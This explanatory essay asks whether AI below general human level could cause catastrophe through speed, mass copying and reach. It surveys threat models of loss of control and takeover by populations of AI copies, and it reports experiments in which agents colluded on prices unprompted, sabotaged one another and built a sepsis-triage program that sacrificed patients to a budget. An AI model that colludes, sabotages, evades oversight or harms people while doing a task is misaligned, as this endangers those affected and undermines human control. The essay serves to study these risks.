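# Can AI be dangerous before it matches general human ability? Speed, copying and direct reach to billions of people

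## What is the argument, and what does "before human level" mean?

Some researchers think an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do catastrophic damage, or help someone else do it, while it is still below people in general ability. They think this is possible because AI systems work fast, anyone with the right file can copy them, and a single system can talk with millions of people in a day. Much of the older literature on AI safety, the study of how AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, is instead about superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly everything.

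General human-level ability here means doing about as well as a competent person across nearly all mental work, including long-term planning and judgement. Current AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The argument starts from this unevenness, which also makes "before human level" hard to define.

### Weights, instances and agents

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by running the network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusting them to reduce its mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent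 experts. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Each running copy of the model is an instance. A company can run many instances from one set of weights, each serving a different user.

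A chatbot answers and then waits. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task using tools, such as a browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, adapts as it goes and works with little or no human oversight. Turning a chatbot into an agent takes little work. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, gave the example of Auto-GPT in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Auto-GPT was wrapper software that repeatedly asked ChatGPT what to do next and then did it. Bengio concluded that a system which only answers questions is safe only as long as nobody builds such a wrapper around it.

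Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access, while others release open-weight models that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall weights once they are published, and that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily and can run it where nobody is monitoring.

Because a model is a file, it has advantages over a person that don't depend on how intelligent it is. A company can add another instance by loading the same weights onto more chips, while a hospital that wants another surgeon has to wait years for someone to train. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists several such advantages of digital systems. Users can move a model from one computer to another, or pause it and resume it later. They can copy its stored memory along with its weights,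 so the new instance starts with the old one's experience. More computing power makes a model think faster or lets it pursue more lines of thought in parallel, and current language models already take in several books within seconds. Instances can also share what they have learned much faster than people can. Bengio compares computers that exchange trillions of model parameters with people who exchange a few bits per second through speech.

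Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes chips and electricity, and Genewein and colleagues allow that brains may use energy more efficiently. But they estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four or more each year. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. So if models at some level of ability are harmless in small numbers but dangerous in large ones, running the large number becomes affordable even if the models never improve.

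### The argument in steps

Different authors put the argument differently, and few set out all of it. Its parts are these:

1. AI abilities are uneven. A system can be far above people at some tasks while it remains below them at others.
2. Some catastrophic harms require only a few abilities, and AI systems may acquire those before the rest.
3. Speed, copying and reach multiply the effect of whatever abilities a system has. (Reach is the number of people a system can address or affect directly, without an intermediary.)
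4. Either someone uses those abilities to do harm, or the system pursues harmful aims that its developers and users did not intend.

If all four hold, catastrophic harm can occur before AI reaches general human-level ability. The first three concern what a system could do. The fourth, which authors often leave unstated, requires misuse or misalignment.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the plainest version of the second premise. It answers the objection that AI which cannot drive a car or fold clothes is nothing to worry about. AI systems "only need a few specific capabilities to cause catastrophe", it argues, and systems able to break into computers or create biological weapons would be a grave risk "even if they couldn't iron a shirt". The logic is hard to fault, but whether it applies depends on how many abilities a given harm requires.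 Creating a biological weapon, for example, is a long project with many different steps, some of them in a laboratory.

It also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Bengio's FAQ includes severe damage to human rights and democracy, as well as the death of a large share of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates severe disruption from two much stronger outcomes, human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's influence over its own future, and notes that proving the first would not prove either of the others. A few abilities might well be enough to cause a disaster that kills many people or halts a country's economy, but it is much harder to believe they would be enough to cause an irreversible one.

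People tend to read too much into Bengio's own statement. In the FAQ's preamble, he writes that an AI need not be "supremely intelligent or completely general", or surpass people at every task, to become a major threat. But he is describing systems he calls superhuman, which outperform people on "a vast array of tasks". Such a system could be worse than people at some tasks and still be well above general human level. On its own, then, the statement does not support the claim that AI could be dangerous below that level.

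Other passages in the FAQ do go that far. One describes an AI that has mastered language but not robotics, and that causes havoc by manipulating people or paying them to act for it. In another, Bengio notes that a virus, the least intelligent entity, could destroy humanity. This example shows that something that copies itself can cause a catastrophe without being intelligent. It shows less about AI, because a virus already carries a complete method for entering cells and using them to multiply, while an AI model would have to work out its own method of spreading or be given one. Elsewhere in the FAQ, however, Bengio judges the ChatGPT-based agents of 2023 not yet dangerous because ChatGPT was not smarter than people. He also calls specialised systems "much safer by nature" because they lack an overall understanding of the world and so are unlikely to escape control.

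The usual source for the third premise is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2023 and then appeared in *Science*. It says that AI systems can act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and communicate at higher bandwidth, and that operators can replicate them "by the millions". The paper is again discussing more advanced systems. It uses the list to support the claim that progress need not stop at human level, and its main worry is generalist AI that outperforms people across many critical fields. Still, none of the listed advantages depends on general ability. For example, a mediocre model is as easy to copy as a brilliant one.

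Running many copies of a model does not help with a task that contains a step at which the model always fails. It does help when success is merely unlikely, provided the attempts differ. If one instance has a one in a thousand chance of getting past some obstacle, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Instances of a single model are not independent, because they share the same weights and therefore many of the same blind spots. The more blind spots they share, the less each extra attempt adds.

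The fourth premise has a convenient formula. Bengio's FAQ asks readers to estimate four probabilities. P(A) is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. P(B) is the chance that someone then deliberately gives it a catastrophic task, and P(C) the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P(D) is the chance that existing defences protect us anyway. The risk is then roughly:

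P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

The middle term is the chance that misuse, misalignment or both occur. With invented values of 0.5 for A, 0.3 each for B and C, and 0.8 for D, the result is about 5%. If we replace the superhuman AI in A with a weaker system that has only a few dangerous abilities, P(A) goes up, perhaps to 1, because such a system is easier to build. But P(D) should go up too, because defences should hold better against a system with gaps. If P(A) is 1 and P(D) rises to 0.95, the total falls to about 2.5%. If P(A) is 1 and P(D) stays at 0.8, the total doubles to about 10%. Much of the disagreement about danger below human level is in effect about how well defences would hold, and whether speed, copying and reach can overwhelm defences that cleverness alone could not.

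Misuse and misalignment also require very different abilities from an AI system. A person who misuses AI supplies the aim, does much of the planning and can step in where the model is weak. Misuse may therefore cause severe harm even when the system has little autonomy, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise argue that an AI need not seek power to be a serious risk, since malicious or reckless use can do as much damage.

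Loss of control, where people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, requires much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and permissions in places that matter. Its list of relevant capabilities, which it calls incomplete, consists of autonomous action, deception, insight into other minds, awareness of its own situation, evasion of oversight, persuasion, and self-replication. Experts disagree about which combination is necessary. But a system that has most of these and can use them together over long periods is not an obvious example of "a few specific capabilities", so the second premise fits misuse better than loss of control.

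### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI could be dangerous before human level may mean any of the following:

- **(a)** A single system below general human level is dangerous.
- **(b)** Many copies of a roughly human-level system are dangerous together, although none of them is superintelligent.
- **(c)** A system that is superhuman in one field is dangerous, whatever it lacks elsewhere.

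All three imply that AI can be dangerous before it is superintelligent. They need different evidence, and a good case for one may not support the other two.

Claim (c) depends heavily on the field. AlphaGo plays the board game Go and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, but being superhuman at these tasks doesn't make either a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more worrying case from 2022, in which researchers changed a drug-discovery AI to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. This is evidence that a narrow system can speed up one stage of a harmful project. It is not evidence for (a), if (a) means a system that carries a project through, because the model only proposed molecules. People chose the goal and would have had to make and test the substances. The case is also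 consistent with Bengio's remark that specialised systems are safer by nature, because he was referring to loss of control, and a narrow tool that is unlikely to escape anyone's control can still be very useful to a poisoner.

Claim (b) assumes that AI systems are generally competent and concerns what large numbers of them could do that a few could not. The writer Holden Karnofsky framed this argument in terms of an AI population. A million capable workers who never sleep would be formidable even if none of them were a genius. But the argument doesn't apply to systems with serious gaps, because a million instances with the same gap are not a million capable workers. Conversely, one agent breaking into a company's network is evidence of what one agent can do, but it doesn't show whether thousands could coordinate.

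In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio mixes (b) with (c). An AI need not cover all human abilities, Bengio wrote, as long as it matches the best people at AI research. One such trained model would provide hundreds of thousands of instances working without a break, and they could quickly build something much more capable. In this argument the superintelligent successor does the damage, rather than the limited early system, so the argument is about how soon the decisive step could come and does not support (a).

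Groups of different systems make the boundaries even less clear. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI at about human level, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, each below that level. The word "superintelligence" raises the same difficulty for (b). Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks, and they expressly allow such a system to consist of millions of instances. Under that definition, a sufficiently large and well-organised population of human-level copies might itself be a superintelligence, and (b) would then describe only populations that fall short of it.

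### Where the line falls in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematical problems that require new insight and independently carrying out projects lasting several days. The list was soon out of date. Genewein and colleagues cite AI results from 2026 that include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch. In software, AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another system found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Few experts in either field could match such work, however long they took.

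The same generation of models makes mistakes that a child would notice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average dropped to 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every attempt. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images.

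How much this unreliability protects anyone depends on the task. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time, and cannot notice or repair an error, completes a chain of 50 steps only about 36% of the time. It will therefore probably fail at a project of that length that allows only one attempt, but 36% is an excellent success rate if the system loses almost nothing by failing and can start again.

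Judgement is harder to measure, and the evidence comes mostly from heavy users' impressions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence but "very low wisdom", in that it solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, was more positive about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick called it "almost" AGI, with gaps that are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. AI lags furthest in physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, which matters for any harm that requires physical action, unless the system can recruit people to carry it out.

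Whether such systems are below human level depends on which people they are compared with, and on which tasks. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. Mollick's standard is most human experts, but only at intellectual work on a computer. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that AI has already reached human level and that "the evidence is clear".

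Others think the question has no good answer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much from one another and that there is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them with a machine. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and treats human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities, which would make it an odd standard for generality.

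*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to make the idea of human level usable by measuring it. It scores systems on ten areas of mental ability taken from psychology. The models of that time scored very unevenly, with almost nothing for long-term memory. The paper also describes "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness, for example by looking up documents it cannot remember. According to the paper, these can create illusions about how general a system is. They still matter for danger, because they can let a system complete a task despite the weakness. A low score for memory therefore does not prove that every task for which people rely on memory is out of reach.

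Because its abilities would be uneven, a system just short of human level could still be far better than people at a great deal of mental work. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are, and the same would then be true of the last system before it. How dangerous that system was would depend largely on which few abilities it still lacked.

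## How much can many copies of a limited system achieve together?

Running more copies of a model can greatly increase how much it gets done, but does not give it an ability it lacks. The usual terms for this come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three ways a system could far surpass human thinking. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and qualitatively much more intelligent, so it can do mental work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do mental work that no other animal can.

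Of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, copying leads most directly to the collective kind, which has limits that the others don't. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that extra members help only if the task splits into parts they can do at the same time, and that they lose time communicating. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once will find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom's definition, which the EA Forum wiki quotes, also requires the group to excel "across many very general domains", so a million copies of a brilliant chess program would not qualify. However, Bostrom thought any of the three kinds could eventually develop the other two.

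### Karnofsky's population argument

Holden Karnofsky set out the argument about an AI population in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He imagined a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

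Karnofsky took his figures, with some adjustments, from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed 10^30 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train the system and 10^14 operations a second to run it. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or a little over 300 million years, so the training hardware could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow from there, perhaps into the billions, as the copies earned money to rent more hardware and found ways to use it more efficiently. He argued that civilisation would be in trouble if that many systems, each with the skills of a well-paid professional, tried to disempower people.

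Karnofsky's argument depends mainly on the assumptions that each copy is as capable as a skilled professional and that the copies cooperate. A system with serious gaps is not that capable. He did not argue in the post that the copies would cooperate, but asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them.

### How many copies, and at what price?

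We can redo the estimate with figures closer to the AI models of the mid-2020s. The formula is:

copy-years = training computation ÷ (computation per token × tokens per second × seconds in a year)

A copy-year is one instance running without a break for a year. Suppose that training took 5 × 10^26 operations, that the model needs 2 × 10^11 operations for each token, and that each instance writes 10 tokens a second, or about 450 words a minute. (A model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, so the second figure fits a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time.) A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so:

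5 × 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^11 × 10 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 8 million copy-years

If training took three months, the same chips could then run about 32 million copies at once for another three months. The copies' combined running time is a fortieth of Karnofsky's estimate, because training uses 2,000 times less computation than Karnofsky assumed, while running each copy uses only 50 times less.

The real number would be lower. Chips must hold each instance's working notes in memory, and when a model writes one token at a time, the chips spend much of their time fetching data instead of calculating. If they calculate at only a tenth of the rate they reached in training, 8 million copy-years become 800,000. Agents also use computation to read documents, code and one another's messages. And the formula measures only running time, so a year an instance spends producing mistaken reasoning counts the same as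 a year of brilliant work.

Running millions of copies is also expensive. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2026, would cost $15 million at public prices, or $50 per million tokens. At that price, one copy writing 10 tokens a second costs about $16,000 a year, and 8 million copies cost about $126 billion. A developer's own costs may be well below its public prices, but a criminal group still could not afford this.

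A copy may not stay so expensive. The research group Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this cost falls 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to our $16,000 copy, a copy of the same ability would cost about $1,200 after one year and less than $100 after two. In their best-known example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with another model less than 18 months later. That 750-fold drop isn't typical, since the average trend would give a drop of about 47-fold over 18 months.

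The average may not hold. Epoch AI's own data begin in 2023 and the earlier years are extrapolated, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. The fall also slows, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later, according to an article about the study on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*. The later rate is a little under five-fold a year, close to the factor of four that Genewein and colleagues use for a fixed workload. Exam questions and chess positions are also short and self-contained, so the price of solving them may be a poor guide to the price of a long project.

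Any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, but the cost of running the best models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). Most people who want very many copies will therefore have to use models that are some way behind the best. Whether that matters depends on how well extra copies can make up for lower ability.

### When can numbers replace skill?

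If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so 300 attempts at 1% give a 95% chance. A model that succeeds 10% of the time reaches the same chance in 29 attempts. In this idealised case, a model with a tenth of the success rate can match a better one by running about ten times as many copies, and falling prices could make the extra copies cheap to run.

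The first difficulty is that someone has to recognise which attempts succeeded. Of the 300 attempts, about three will work. If a checker wrongly approves 1% of the failures, it will approve about three of those too, so about half of the approved answers will be wrong. Making more attempts doesn't help, because the number of false successes grows in proportion to the number of real ones.

Whether many copies can make up for a lack of skill depends even more on whether anyone can check the intermediate steps. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model gets each one right 1% of the time. If only the final result reveals success, one full attempt in 10 billion works, and a 95% chance of success takes about 30 billion attempts, which is hopelessly impractical. If each step can be checked before the next begins, about 2,300 attempts at single steps give the same chance, which is a practical number.

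Copies of a model also share blind spots, which limits what they can achieve together. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time on half of all problems and never on the rest, so its average success rate is 1%. For a problem picked at random, 300 attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success, and a million attempts give no more than that. If the success rate were 1% on every problem, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance.

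Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that copies of a model tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and often run on different models. Someone running many copies can also assign them different approaches, but has to think of those approaches first.

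Copies can divide up a single job as well as repeat it, and here the limit comes from the steps that must happen in order. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up when n copies share the fraction f of the work that can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, and 90 of those days consist of work that can be split among copies. Ten copies would finish the project about five times faster. A thousand copies would finish the shared part in a couple of hours, but the other ten days of work would remain. The project would therefore go about ten times faster than with one copy, so the extra 990 copies would only roughly double the speed that ten copies reach.

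Anthropic has met this limit itself. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that human review of that code has become a new bottleneck. Someone who doesn't care about quality or safety can skip the review, but physical experiments still take time. A harmful project that needs several of them one after another will therefore gain much less from extra copies than one done entirely on computers.

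### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations shows what many AI agents can achieve together under the right conditions. The problem was whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. It was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had been stuck on it for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how AI agents proved that the fluid can do so when a smooth outside force acts on it.

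OpenAI's staff began on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They split the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave the groups different versions of the question, so some looked for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, showed them this result and encouraged the groups to try varied approaches. Later it collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents had the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

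If all 10,000 agents had run from start to finish, their combined running time would have been about 100 years. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, or about 40 a second each, which is four times the speed assumed in our copy-year calculation. At that speed, the total would be 2 million copy-years instead of 8 million. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens, which suggests they did most of their thinking separately. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

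Mathematics is close to an ideal task for a large team of agents. A long proof breaks up into smaller claims that different agents can try to prove, and software can check each attempt without anyone having to judge whether it is convincing. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and one correct proof is enough. No step requires a laboratory, and nobody is trying to stop the agents. Attackers rarely have all these advantages, since a failed attempt at a real target may alert the people defending it.

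It is also hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed. The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the company has not published a comparison with a smaller team or a weaker model. People also chose the problem and guided the agents. The result is good evidence that 10,000 instances of a very strong model can work productively on one problem, but much weaker evidence about what 10,000 instances of a mediocre model could do.

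An experiment with software flaws gives a better idea of how much skill matters when the number of agents stays the same. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents running on Opus 4.8, a less capable Claude model, found 41 in the same set-up.

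Working together made less difference. A comparison group of Mythos Preview agents, which searched assigned parts of the code without communicating, found 21 vulnerabilities using about a quarter as many tokens as the team. But about half of the team's findings lay outside those parts, and within them the two methods found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so the team found many that the separate agents missed. Its members also built their own tools and began to specialise. Anthropic expects such teams to prove more effective than uncoordinated searching.

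### Do copies work well together?

Teams of agents have much more trouble when each member depends on what the others do. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. All the games were bad. Giving the agents fixed roles, or making one of them chief executive, changed little. Agents running on the older models kept proposing conflicting changes and then abandoning them, and this got much worse as the groups grew. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by not working in one another's files. Only those running on Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared their work and got most of it accepted.

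Groups were also poor at pooling what they knew. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while individual members held other facts that should have decided the choice. A single agent with all the information almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

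But copies can coordinate easily when all they have to do is behave alike. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. This supports Karnofsky's assumption to some extent, because nobody had told the agents to cooperate.

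However, copies with the same weights do not necessarily have the same aims. When three instances of one model had orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages, they mistook one another for saboteurs and retaliated with sabotage. Most runs with the older models either ended by force or never ended, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Coordination between copies seems to be improving, though unevenly.

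### Are teams as safe as single agents?

A team that coordinates badly is less able to do harm on purpose but may do more harm by accident. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and software company. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical rules.

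Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tried to find out why. They asked either one agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 it had to catch, at $4,000 each, already exceeded the budget. The agents knew that a missed case was fatal, and had to decide how to trade lives against money.

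The teams saved money in ways that left patients worse off. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two other models. More capable models did not make worse teams on every task, however. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

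Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer was assigned its own part of the program. The teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed less of the harm it would do, and were less likely to fix what they noticed. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. On the news task, the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

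Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. In most cases this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. The study covers only Claude models and fairly small teams, but a developer that finds a single instance careful can't assume that a large group of instances will be careful too.

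In the studies by Shen, Srinivasan and their colleagues, every member of a team worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined agents that serve different people but share a resource. It compared teams of these agents with a single agent acting for everybody, in 77 scenarios across four settings, using five models from three developers.

In the setting with the largest gaps, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run on a shared computing budget too small to cover every job. A single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team achieved 30% if its members could message one another and 7% if they could not. The teams did worse partly because many agents never did anything. As teams running on Sonnet 5 grew from 4 members to 16, the share of members that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

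Communication did not always help, either. In one setting, agents had to find urgent appointments for their patients in a fully booked clinic. For four of the five models, teams did at least as well when their agents couldn't message one another, though these agents could still read shared patient notes. In another setting, where agents placed group orders and bookings, they often committed before reading their messages. The agent that finalised the order had almost always been sent one user's special request, but had seen it in only 47% to 67% of cases.

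These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the weakness of teams, because the single agent had access to everyone's requests from the start. The failures were also fairly easy to fix. Clearer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams in the clinic from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In the computing task, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the single agent, though teams of 16 did not.

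None of these fixes required a more intelligent model. A person using many copies for harm could also appoint a lead and write clear instructions, and the copies would all work for that person. Poor coordination therefore protects better against copies that nobody directs than against a human attacker who knows how to organise them.

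## When are AI systems too fast for people to stop them?

An AI system is too fast to stop when it can do serious damage before people can notice and respond. That depends as much on the people as on the system. An agent that writes far faster than anyone can read is still easy to control if someone must approve its important actions first. Even simple software can ruin a company if nobody there knows when to switch it off.

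### How fast do AI systems work?

Each of OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 40 tokens a second, or roughly 1,800 words a minute. That is about 36 times as fast as adults typically type (about 50 words a minute) and 7.5 times as fast as they typically read English (about 240). Keeping up with all 10,000 agents would have taken about 75,000 people reading without a break.

Agents act more slowly than they write, because they reason before each step and then wait for a page to load or a program to finish. If an agent writes 200 tokens before each command and waits five seconds for the result, it takes about six actions a minute. A skilled operator can match that for a while when the commands are routine, but not when each one requires reading several pages of output. An agent can also write a short program that then carries out thousands of actions automatically. In 2025, Anthropic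 reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage, and that at the peak of the attack the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Much of the speed in such cases comes from ordinary software run by the model.

Agents also work without rest, so one can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee. The 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on their proof would fill eleven eight-hour days. These long hours matter less for control than the fact that agents keep working at night and at weekends, when fewer people are watching.

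New models also arrive quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced models can break into simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's hardest network, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The institute described a rapid advance since April 2026, so defences that a company planned in the spring may have been outdated by the end of the year.

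### The argument from loss of control

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, explains how speed might lead to an existential risk (x-risk), a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. AI may change technology and society very rapidly. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster changes leave them with less control. Events could eventually move so fast that people play almost no part in them. A future that people do not help to choose will probably be bad for them.

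The page compares stopping an AI system to stopping a car. A car travels some distance while the driver reacts, and even perfect brakes cannot shorten that distance. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 42 metres before braking, and twice as far at twice the speed.

"Speed" could mean several things in this argument. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, or developers may produce new AI systems faster than earlier technologies of similar importance were developed. AI may also speed up social change or the invention of other things, such as weapons. A limited system can easily act fast, but inventing new weapons quickly takes considerable ability. AI Impacts, drawing on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also argues that fast AI development could leave researchers and governments little time to learn from the first serious warning signs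 before highly capable agents arrive.

Grace and colleagues also list five counterarguments:

- AI may not speed up progress much more than other kinds of technology do.
- Deliberate steering may play little part in whether civilisations survive.
- AI will probably speed up the detection of risks, and the response to them, as well as the risks themselves.
- Anyone predicting something as rare as the destruction of humanity should have to meet a high burden of proof.
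- The argument seems to apply to many technologies, so it may be a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

The burden of proof is lower for a catastrophe short of extinction, because fast software has already caused large accidents. The point about detection matters more, since speed is only a problem if the response is slower than the threat. People also may not lose out whenever events move too fast for them. An airbag inflates without the driver's approval, and nobody would want it to wait. But an airbag has one simple job, and engineers have tested it thousands of times, while few of the tasks people give to AI agents are as simple or as well tested.

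### A simple model of response time

The car comparison translates into a formula:

harm before a stop = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

If a system works ten times faster and people respond as slowly as before, it does ten times as much harm before they stop it. The time people have to stop it is the loss they can tolerate divided by the rate at which the system causes losses. If they can tolerate a loss of $20 million and the system loses $10 million a minute, they have two minutes to notice, decide and act.

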